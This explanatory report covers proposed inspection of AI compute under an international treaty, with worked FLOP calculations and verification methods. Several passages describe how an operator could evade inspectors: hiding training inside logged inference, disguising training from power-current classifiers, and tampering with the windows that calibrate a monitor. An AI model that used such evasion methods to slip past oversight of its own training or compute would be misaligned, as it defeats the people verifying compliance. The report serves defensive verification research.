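# Inspecting AI Compute: Rules for Exempt Activities, Emergencies and Transfers

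## What compute inspection checks, and the three cases it must allow for

Compute inspection is a proposed way to enforce limits on AI training. "Compute" means the processing capacity of AI chips, or the amount of calculation they have done. Inspectors from an international body or a rival government would visit data centres, count the AI chips, and check whether the work running on them matches what the owner has declared. The idea comes from nuclear and chemical arms control, where inspectors have decades of practice in comparing governments' declarations with what they find on site, but no treaty yet applies it to AI.

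Because inspectors cannot watch every chip at every moment, the rules must specify which activities are exempt from inspection, what an operator may do in an emergency before reporting it, and how chips may be moved between sites. A state that wanted to cheat would look for loopholes in these rules first.

### Why inspectors would look at chips

Nobody can yet reliably tell what an AI model can do by examining it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, says that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and identifies computing power as one of the more promising things to check instead. Advanced training requires it, and the amount that frontier models use has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. The chips needed fill large buildings, which makes them easier to find than data or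 algorithms. They also can't be copied like files but must be made in a factory, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

Price helps too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the cost of sixteen H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip, at about $500,000 in 2025. A thousand would come to some $31 million before anyone paid for a building or electricity. Frontier training takes thousands, so it leaves invoices, construction permits and a large power bill behind it. (The two documents are not wholly independent of each other. Aaron Scher took part in the expert roundtable that informed the UN brief.)

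Compute inspection has weak points. The UN board notes that developers can rent capacity in another country, which defeats a check that depends on where the hardware is or how it was shipped. Algorithmic progress is a slower problem but may be a worse one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cuts the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that held for four years, a result that once took a thousand chips would take about twelve in the same time, and inspectors would have to find hardware that fits in a cupboard. Scher and colleagues conclude that a treaty must restrict some AI research as well as chips, a step they call controversial and normally a bad idea.

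### Training, inference and the size of a run

A training run is a computation that changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running a trained model, as when a user asks a chatbot a question. Proposals for a halt or a cap mainly restrict training, because new abilities come from training, and leave most inference alone. The same chips do both, so an inspector who has counted them to estimate how much computation a site could do in a month must still find out what the chips were used for.

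Training can also involve inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the developer then adjusts its parameters according to the results. Scher and colleagues count this whole process as training. They also count fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, but not prompting, which changes no parameters. They accept that a model dangerous enough in ordinary use would require controls on inference, and that these would be more invasive.

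The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP: single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The total is a product of four quantities:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach, always less than one because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Suppose that 1,000 of them run for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation:

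1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Ten thousand chips would reach the same total in three days, and a hundred would need three hundred days. An inspector can therefore learn very little from the number of chips without also knowing how long and how hard they ran.

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation and number format. Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s would take around a week to do 10²² FLOP. That is true only if the chips run at their full 16-bit peak; at 40 per cent utilisation, the formula gives 18 days. H100s also run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an operator could choose whichever way of counting made a run look smaller. The draft prevents this by using the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the number of operations in the format used.

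### Whether a declaration is correct, and whether it is complete

Inspection starts from a declaration, a standing statement by a state or an operator of what chips it has, where they are and what they do. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the rules require. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material, also checks declarations for both correctness and completeness, and the two checks involve quite different work.

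Say a company declares 2,000 chips in one hall, all of them running inference. Inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the list, and test the claim about inference with methods ranging from power readings to rerunning part of the work. With enough access, they can determine whether the declaration is correct. But these checks can't reveal a second hall that the company never mentioned. Inspectors need evidence from outside the declared site to find one. Scher and colleagues list several sources, including sales records, electricity consumption, satellite and other intelligence, whistleblowers, and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site that the state did not offer. Such evidence can make a hidden site less likely, but it can't prove that there is none.

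One objection to searching for old chips is that factories make so many new ones that a regime could track only those, and the existing stock would become insignificant. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's total. This seems right, because ten thousand unmonitored chips can do the same amount of computation in a week however many others exist.

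The MIRI draft (the treaty text in Scher and colleagues' paper, named here after their institute) follows declaration with notification, monitoring and inspection. A state has 120 days to hand over a register of its large clusters, listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and the connections between them, and must update it at least every 90 days. Before each sizeable training run, the state must also give notification of the code, the data and the expected FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. During the run, the treaty's technical body monitors progress and may ask for saved copies of the partly trained model and order a pause. Inspectors compare the hardware and records with everything the state has told them.

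The UN board describes a lighter arrangement, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips confirms the notice before granting access. In both schemes the later steps depend on the earlier ones, because an inspector can't tell whether anything is wrong in a room full of chips without a declaration to compare it with.

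### Exemptions, emergencies and transfers

An exemption frees an activity, a quantity or a site from some or all of these checks. For example, a university department might have eight H100s that students use to fine-tune small language models. If every such department had to register and admit inspectors, the inspectors would spend their time on thousands of harmless sites, and the departments would be intruded on for no gain in safety. For the same reason, the UN board would start with large training runs only.

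If the rules allow some chips to stay off the register, an unregistered chip no longer proves a violation. An inspector who hears of one has to ask how many others are near it or share a network with it. A few unregistered chips can also exceed the reporting threshold if they run for long enough. Eight H100s at 40 per cent utilisation do about 10²³ FLOP in a year, ten times the size at which the MIRI draft starts to require notice of a run. The department would still be legally required to report a run that long, but nobody would be checking.

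An emergency operation is an activity that the rules allow to begin before the notice or approval it would normally need. Suppose a fire breaks out at a declared data centre, and within the hour the operator moves a hospital group's diagnostic software to a second site whose chips the declaration lists as idle. A sensible regime would not make the hospital wait for approval. Forbidding the move would also lead operators to break the rule, with public sympathy, and get used to breaking rules.

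But the operator decides, at least at first, whether there is an emergency, and inspectors do not know that the chips at the second site are in use, or for what, until the notice arrives. How much this matters depends on the size of the site. On the figures above, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days without notice, while a hundred could do a hundredth of that computation. Evidence may also disappear in the meantime, some of it for innocent reasons, such as a fire that destroys logs.

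A transfer is the movement of chips between sites, owners or countries. Transfers are common, and a treaty that banned them would soon lose the support of the industry it regulates. Suppose an operator sends forty racks by road to a new data centre where electricity is cheaper. During the journey, neither site can show the racks to an inspector. The old site reports forty fewer, and the new one has nothing to report yet. If thirty-eight arrive, the loss will be noticed only if both sites list serial numbers and someone compares the two records. A chain of custody, which records who held each item at every moment of the journey, is meant to catch such losses. A gap left by a transfer can also last longer than one left by late notice of an emergency, because the emergency ends but a missing chip keeps working for years.

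One event can involve all of these rules. After the fire, the operator ships the surviving racks elsewhere, writes off the burnt ones, and perhaps sells a few working chips to small buyers whose clusters are exempt. To establish whether 200 chips burnt or only 150, inspectors then have to apply the rules for emergencies, transfers and exemptions together. The MIRI draft addresses part of this problem by treating broken chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction.

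### Where things stand in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no treaty provides for the inspection of AI compute. The UN board cites laws and initiatives in the European Union, the United States and China that provide some oversight by making developers report on their systems and submit to audits. States have only held talks with each other, mostly about subjects other than compute inspection.

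The most important talks are between Washington and Beijing. The two governments had held a first dialogue on AI by 24 September, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At their summit in Washington days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two sides were to meet again by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

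Not much has come of it so far. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi's published remarks were more general. He called for AI to remain always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The military understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human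 control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, so inspectors have nothing to check.

The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site udn.com. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, describes Chinese expectations for the round. It names three subjects, which do not include compute inspection: a common classification of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider exchange that gives more countries a voice.

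The incident channel comes closest to any of this because it is a form of notification. It would be used to report accidents, however, and nobody has proposed using it to give advance notice of training runs. Even for accident reports, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which are serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

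The United States acts alone on chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent remotely. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Under such export controls, a government seeks some of the information an inspector would, such as where a chip is and who uses it. But the information is about another country's companies, and the government offers no view of its own data centres in return.

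### The MIRI draft agreement

The only way to see how exceptions might work in a treaty is therefore to read proposals. The fullest, from November 2025, is by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit known for arguing that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. They want to halt, possibly for decades, any development that leads towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their proposal contains treaty articles with definitions and deadlines, and a commentary that cites precedents from earlier arms control.

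Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget and approve challenge inspections. The Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check how their owners use them, and propose changes to the technical rules. The Council would appoint the Technical Body's Director-General and could recall them. In urgent cases, the Director-General could change the limits on training or cluster size immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

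The Council takes its positive decisions by consensus, and each member may veto decisions of the technical body. The United States and China would probably not join on any other terms. But read alone, Article III would let either country block a challenge inspection of its own territory by withholding consent. For reassurance, the draft relies on each country watching the other independently, with its own intelligence services and its own inspectors on site.

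Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, leave much of the detail to unwritten annexes, and say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They also write that precedents show a mechanism to be feasible, which is a weaker claim than saying it will work. Their rules are designed for a halt, so people who would accept only a cap on training might borrow the register and the transfer rules but want far more generous exemptions.

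The aim is clearest in the definitions in Article II. If a developer exceeds the training limits without authorisation from the technical body, the parties are to assume that it was trying to build superintelligence, whatever its actual intent. A company that exceeded a limit in the confusion after a fire would therefore start out accused of the most serious breach in the treaty.

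## Measuring training at a declared data centre

Suppose a company has declared a data centre with 10,000 H100s and says all of them run inference. To find out whether the site has also trained a model, inspectors first count and identify the chips. They then calculate the most training those chips could have done since the last visit, obtain a log of the chips' work, test samples of the log, and decide how to treat any chip time it doesn't explain. Governments could start counting chips now, but inspectors would need tools for the later steps that researchers have tested only on a small scale, if at all.

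Looking around the halls helps very little with those later steps. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, points out that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI study (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), says that governments could begin physical inspections immediately if they let foreign inspectors into their data centres. The inspectors would count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to make sure that no declared chip leaves. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the study adds that they would examine the chips for tampering.

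H100s usually sit eight to a server, so the example site has about 1,250 servers. Seals largely spare inspectors from opening them all at every visit. A seal breaks visibly when someone opens the cabinet, so inspectors need to recount only where they find one broken. The International Atomic Energy Agency already works this way on a large scale. Scher and colleagues quote its figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities around the world.

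To find rooms that the operator has left off the plan, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, that inspectors compare the building with its declared design and visit it during construction, as nuclear inspectors do. They also want each chip to have a unique identifier that is hard to fake, since a label with a serial number can be moved to another chip. With these precautions, counting the chips is the most dependable of the five steps, but it doesn't show what the chips have been doing.

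### The most the chips could have done

The count goes into the formula for the size of a training run. For 10,000 H100s working for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the result is:

10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The MIRI draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also forbids further training of existing models above 10²³. The example site could do ten times the forbidden amount in a month, so its capacity alone can't show that it is complying. Capacity is enough only at small sites, such as one with a hundred H100s, where inspectors visiting monthly would have plenty of time to notice a forbidden run before it finished.

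Forty per cent utilisation is an assumption about ordinary practice, and an operator with good engineers may do better. Scher and colleagues base their one-week figure for 16 H100s on 50 per cent utilisation with 8-bit numbers, which they call realistic but optimistic. On that assumption, the example site could do 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. A cautious inspector would use this higher figure as the ceiling and ask the operator to explain why the true figure is lower.

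### The workload log

The explanation is a log of what each group of chips did and when. Baker and colleagues propose that the log cover the models, the training data and code, the intermediate results and hardware utilisation. These are an AI company's most valuable secrets, and no company would hand them to a rival government.

Hashes can get around this. A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. The operator gives inspectors a hash of each log entry as the work happens and keeps the entry itself. If the inspectors later choose that entry for a test, the operator must produce a file that matches the hash. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design on MIRI's website, relies on random sampling from records fixed in this way. The operator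 must hand over the hashes before learning which entries inspectors will test, because otherwise it could make those entries true and falsify the rest.

Hashes prevent the operator from changing an entry later, but the entry may have been false from the start, or the operator may have left some work out. Inspectors therefore need a record that the operator did not write. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes creating one with a device at the data centre's connection to the outside world. The device would capture, hash and timestamp all traffic in both directions, and the operator would later have to show that the declared jobs account for it. A hidden training run needs data going in and usually a model coming out, so the operator would have to pass off that traffic as part of a declared job.

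The device copies the signal with passive optical splitters, which contain no processor that one side might have tampered with. It must also remove hidden messages in the timing of the traffic and in the headers of data packets, because hashing doesn't catch those. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which is cheap, but it hasn't been built yet. Cameras or guards would have to deal with anyone who carries a disk out of the building.

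Taps inside the data centre would reveal more, since the chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of data with each other. But according to Baker and colleagues, tapping all of this traffic would require redesigning proprietary hardware, some of which is packaged with the chips. If the traffic is encrypted, inspectors would also need the key.

### Running samples again

Recomputation tests whether a log entry is true. Inspectors pick a piece of declared work, run it again with the same model, code and data, and compare the result with the one in the log. They can do this for a small sample and still learn a lot about the whole log. If a fraction *f* of the entries is false and inspectors test *n* entries at random, the chance that they pick at least one false entry is:

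1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the entries are false, 59 tests give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The same chance requires 299 tests if 1 per cent are false, and about 3,000 if 0.1 per cent are. The length of the log barely affects these numbers. At the example site, a log that divides each server's month into one-minute blocks would have 54 million entries, and rerunning 3,000 of them would take one server 50 hours.

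The formula assumes that a rerun exposes every false entry it hits, which is too optimistic. Two honest runs of the same job can give slightly different numbers, because chips round their results and may add them up in a different order, so the comparison must allow some tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The customer uses hashes to check whether anyone has altered the recorded data, and separately checks that the recomputed numbers agree within the rounding error.

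Deliberate deception is a harder problem than rounding. Baker and colleagues say that an operator might be able to forge records for results it never computed, and they list tests for such forgeries among the open research problems.

Inspectors also need somewhere to do the reruns. A company won't send its model to a foreign laboratory, and the inspectors can't trust results from the company's own chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a small separate cluster where the inspectors provide and secure the machines and the inspected side controls how much information leaves. Scher and Thiergart consider mutually trusted computing infrastructure hard to achieve. The MIRI design would repeat the recomputation on several kinds of trusted hardware, so that a fault hidden in one would make its results differ from the others.

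The online essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates several methods by whether governments could install them securely with a year's notice. Its rating for recomputation of outputs is "probably", though it adds that hidden messages may still make up more than 1 per cent of the traffic.

Even a perfect rerun can show only that a server's answers came from the declared model, not that the server needed a full minute to produce them. An operator could do the declared inference in 50 seconds, train for ten, and log the whole minute as inference, and every entry would still pass the test. To catch this, inspectors have to measure how heavily the chips were used.

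### Power, heat and network traffic

Sensors outside a chip can record its power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. Baker and colleagues explain that hidden work would make the declared jobs seem slower than they should be, raise the chips' power use above what those jobs require, or produce a detailed pattern of readings that does not fit the work in the log.

Researchers tried this several times in 2026. In one approach, they record examples of training and inference, including some attempts at disguise, and fit a classifier to tell them apart. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports two such studies. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training from a chip's electric current with 97 per cent accuracy on kinds of model not included in the classifier's examples. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent across nine types of chip, using measurements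 from the chips themselves.

Both classifiers did worse against some disguises they had not been trained on. When the operator diluted low-rank adaptation, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that changes relatively few numbers, detection fell to 43 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's study and to between 48 and 88 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's. Gargiulo and Kulp restored it to at least 98 per cent by adding a second test, which checks for each update of the model's parameters, but a new disguise might defeat that test as well.

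Kimpson's own experiment, dated 24 November, used a current probe clamped to the supply of one H200, a successor to the H100, to record 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. Kimpson then trained a statistical model only on permitted work, meaning idling and inference, to flag anything else, so there was no need to guess how training might be disguised. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. Used as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

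This is the best result so far for reading a chip's activity from outside, but it comes from one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Kimpson did not test whether an operator could evade the detector by repeatedly adjusting the disguise. The false-alarm rate of one in 8.8 hours is based on a single event, but if it held for each of 10,000 chips, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

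The monitor also depends on a clean recording of permitted work, made on the operator's chips. One part of the recording teaches the monitor what permitted work looks like, and the other sets the level at which it raises an alarm. When Kimpson left idling out of both parts, the mistake was obvious because the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip idled. When idling was missing only from the teaching part, the alarm level rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It never gave a false alarm either, so there was no sign of the mistake.

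An operator could produce the same effect on purpose. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, a minute and a half's worth, to the 340 windows that set the alarm level. The monitor then failed to detect one run in which training shared the chip with inference. Feeding the monitor known training is a good test in other cases, but it does not reveal this tampering, because undisguised training still sets off the alarm. Inspectors would have to control the chip completely while they record the windows that set the alarm level, perhaps by erasing the chip and loading their own software.

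### Limiting the bandwidth between chips

Inspectors could instead make large-scale training difficult. In ordinary training, chips work on different parts of the data and then exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter. In inference, a group of chips sends out mostly text. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a slow link to everything outside it.

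A rough calculation shows why this could work. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, produces 200 gigabytes of gradients. Exchanging them once over a link of 100 megabits a second would take nearly four and a half hours, and an ordinary training run makes many thousands of exchanges. The same link could carry about three million tokens (words or parts of words) every second, which should be ample for a chatbot. According to the essay on slowing AI training, governments could securely install limiters that cap links at as little as 100 kilobits a second, given one year's notice. At that speed a single exchange would take half a year, but the limit would also slow a busy inference service.

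This is the closest option to a quick technical solution. It requires physical access and modest changes to existing equipment, and inspectors don't have to see any code. But a group of 128 H100s can still train a model on its own. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would perform 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP in 30 days, which is more than the MIRI draft allows for further training of an existing model.

Developers are also getting better at training over slow links, by exchanging less data or exchanging it less often. Scher and Thiergart call this one of the main difficulties of verification. Scher and colleagues say that the contrast between the needs of training and inference holds for 2025 algorithms, and their draft would prohibit research into training methods that could be used outside monitored sites. Reinforcement learning weakens the contrast further, because much of its computation is inference.

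### Attestation and cryptographic proof

In principle, a chip could produce the evidence itself. In a process called attestation, the chip uses a secret key built into its hardware to sign a statement about the software it is running. Confidential computing, which some NVIDIA chips already offer, combines attestation with a protected area that even the chip's owner can't read. The Oxford Martin initiative says this works today, on a limited scale, for low-sensitivity computations. Baker and colleagues think security features on the chip could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, because inspectors wouldn't have to infer the chip's activity from outside.

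However, attestation is only as reliable as the protection of the key, and the government being inspected owns the chip and can take it apart. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Hardware flaws often can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

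*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that attestation still needs research and development before it is good enough for governance. It also says that confidential computing does not yet work across several AI chips, but its source is an April 2025 report, which mentioned NVIDIA's suggestion that the next generation would support this.

A separate guard processor might avoid the need to replace the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe one that sits beside each AI chip in an enclosure designed to destroy the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the log and control which other chips the chip can communicate with. In November 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

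In a cryptographic proof, the operator produces a mathematical certificate that a particular computation gave a particular result, and anyone can check the certificate without seeing the model or trusting the hardware. In November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype that can prove that a specific language model generated a specific reply. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

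A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes around 17 seconds. Producing the proof has an overhead of about 72 times per GPU compared with ordinary inference, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. No operator could prove every reply with that much overhead. If inspectors demanded proofs for one reply in a thousand, the site would need about 7 per cent more chip time, which is bearable.

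FlashProve proves inference, not training. Even a perfect set of proofs for a site's replies wouldn't show inspectors what the chips did between replies, which is also a gap in recomputation. There is some doubt about the software too, because Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all agree.

Training is a much larger computation to prove. Pierre Peigné and two colleagues argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that such proofs could become feasible within about 36 months, with an overhead of less than 10 per cent of the training. Their paper is a blueprint with thirteen open problems. In the MIRI design for near-term use, such proofs are a tentative plan B.

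### How soon inspectors could rely on these methods

Baker and colleagues arrange the methods into six layers. Each could verify compliance without the others if fully developed. Three use hardware: security features on the chips, network taps, and sensors combined with recomputation. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. A large training project is hard to keep secret from those who work on it. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini.

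Baker and colleagues think the personnel layers could start with little preparation, though a government might defeat them by using a few loyal, closely watched engineers. There will also be fewer people to question as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues give no date for the hardware layers, but expect that operators could get around them until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially.

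Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin initiative, that states could not yet verify an agreement to regulate data-centre computations, but could after five years of serious effort. That effort would have to produce special verification hardware for data centres and a data centre that both sides have verified, where they could run tests without revealing secrets. Existing hardware is enough for less demanding agreements, such as one to pool resources for a shared project.

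Scher and Thiergart sound more hopeful. They think many agreements could be verified even if governments needed them very soon, but they too say that the vast majority of the methods require years of research. Scher and colleagues more recently estimated that secure on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, plus one or two years to fit to existing chips.

The disagreement is mostly about how much intrusion a government would tolerate. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that a treaty must cover computations by armies and intelligence agencies, which would never give foreign inspectors access. If both are right, a government willing to accept permanent foreign inspectors in its commercial data centres could join a verifiable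 treaty years before one that insists on protecting every secret.

All these dates also assume that somebody pays for the work. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for guard processors in 2024, with another $2–10 million expected for related hardware from 2025. Together, these sums would buy a few hundred H100s. Interest has grown since then, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems. The field is still very small, given that a treaty between great powers might depend on solving this problem.

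### What an unexplained 5 per cent could hide

No combination of these methods will account for every second of chip time. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online essay on verification between hostile states, suggests a sensible standard under which any evasion is either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. Deciding how much evasion is too small to matter requires a calculation.

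Suppose that inspectors at the example site confirm 95 per cent of the chip time in a 30-day period and can't explain the remaining 5 per cent. This is equivalent to 500 chips working all month, or the whole site for 36 hours:

0.05 × 1.0 × 10²⁵ ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP

The residue is half the limit of 10²⁴, so on these assumptions it is too small to hide a forbidden training run within the month. But developers can save a partly trained model and continue later, and a second month like the first would bring the total to 10²⁴. If the operator trained with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the number of operations would double and one month would be enough to reach the limit. The residue is also fifty times the size at which the MIRI draft requires approval for a training run, and five times its limit for further training of an existing model.

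The share of chip time that an inspector can safely leave unexplained depends on the size of the site. The table gives the share that would be enough to complete a training run of each size in 30 days, at 40 per cent utilisation.

| H100s at the site | 10²² FLOP (approval required) | 10²³ FLOP (limit for existing models) | 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for new models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 98% |
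| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

A treaty that tolerated a residue of 5 per cent everywhere would be strict with small data centres but would let five forbidden runs a month go undetected at the largest. A better treaty would set the tolerance in FLOP and add up the residues of all the sites in a country over a year. Baker and colleagues recognise that small violations of different kinds could combine into a large one, and suggest setting the threshold for each kind at half the overall threshold.

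Some of the residue will have innocent causes, such as failed jobs, repairs, or chips waiting for data. Inspectors can check how much of it was idle time, because an idle chip draws much less current than a busy one. If meter readings show that four of the five points were idle time, the residue falls to 1 × 10²³ FLOP.

A training run can also be hidden within the hours logged as inference. Suppose the log lists every chip as running inference at 40 per cent utilisation all month, when the inference needed only 36. The other four points amount to 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a full forbidden run, and the log would show no gaps. To detect this from the log, inspectors would have to know, to within a few per cent, how fast the declared work could have run on those chips. Baker and colleagues list that estimate among the unsolved problems. Kimpson's monitor is promising because it responds to the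 pattern of the current and does not need an exact utilisation figure.

### Switching off what inspectors cannot verify

Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, if the technical body decides that its methods can't provide sufficient assurance about some chips, the operator must power them off. Inspectors, or another method the body has approved, must then continually verify that the chips stay off.

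Watching a chip that is switched off is far easier than interpreting one that is running. When the chip is off, inspectors have no log to test and no trade secrets to protect, and they could do most of the monitoring with a power meter and some seals. Permanent inspectors also have precedents in civilian industry. Scher and colleagues mention that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two in every commercial nuclear power plant.

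The operator bears the cost. At 2025 prices, the example site contains more than $300 million worth of H100s, which go out of date in a few years whether they run or not. Companies therefore have a strong reason to accept monitoring and help improve it, but their governments also have a reason to dispute every adverse decision. The draft makes those decisions harder for the technical body to defend because it leaves "sufficient assurance" undefined. A figure in FLOP, like the one calculated above, would be harder to dispute.

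The fallback might also apply much more often than a fallback normally would. Scher and colleagues expect that, until remote monitoring matures, verification would probably require either a continuous presence on site or switching off the chips. If Harack and colleagues are right that nobody can yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, a technical body that took Article VII literally would start by shutting down a large part of the world's AI chips, including those that run services the treaty is meant to permit.

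The draft allows milder measures. The technical body may limit the bandwidth between chips, the speed at which they calculate or read their memory, and the precision of the numbers they use. It could presumably also have an operator switch off some of the chips. If the example site were cut from 10,000 chips to 1,000, an unexplained 5 per cent of its compute would shrink to 5 × 10²² FLOP a month. At that rate, the unexplained compute would take 20 months to reach the limit for a new model, but only six days to reach the size at which a training run requires approval.

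## Exempting small clusters and small training runs

Counting chips, testing logs and reading power meters take inspectors' time and burden operators, so a treaty needs a size below which these checks aren't required. The MIRI draft sets one limit for training runs, in FLOP, and another for groups of chips, in H100-equivalents. Because nobody will be inspecting the exempt groups, the chip limit should be low enough that a group below it would be too slow to finish a forbidden training run in any reasonable time.

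### The limits in the MIRI draft

Under Article IV of the draft, a developer may carry out a training run of less than 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Larger runs need approval, up to the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model or 10²³ for an existing one. The technical body may grant exceptions for purposes such as medicine.

Scher and colleagues chose 10²² FLOP because hobbyists would not reach it by accident and because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. They put the prohibition slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms. The EU, by comparison, attaches extra duties to models only at 10²⁵ FLOP. They set the lower limit for existing models because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the prohibited size by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these,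 so a treaty can't recall them, but it can forbid large modifications.

A covered chip cluster must be in a declared facility and open to monitoring. A set of AI chips is a covered cluster if its combined speed exceeds that of 16 H100s or its combined memory exceeds their 1,280 gigabytes. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together over a network. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are a covered cluster, apparently even if they belong to three different tenants. A set that exceeds neither limit may stay where it is, and nobody has to register it.

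To justify 16 chips, Scher and colleagues rely on their assumption of 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation:

16 × 989 × 10¹² × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

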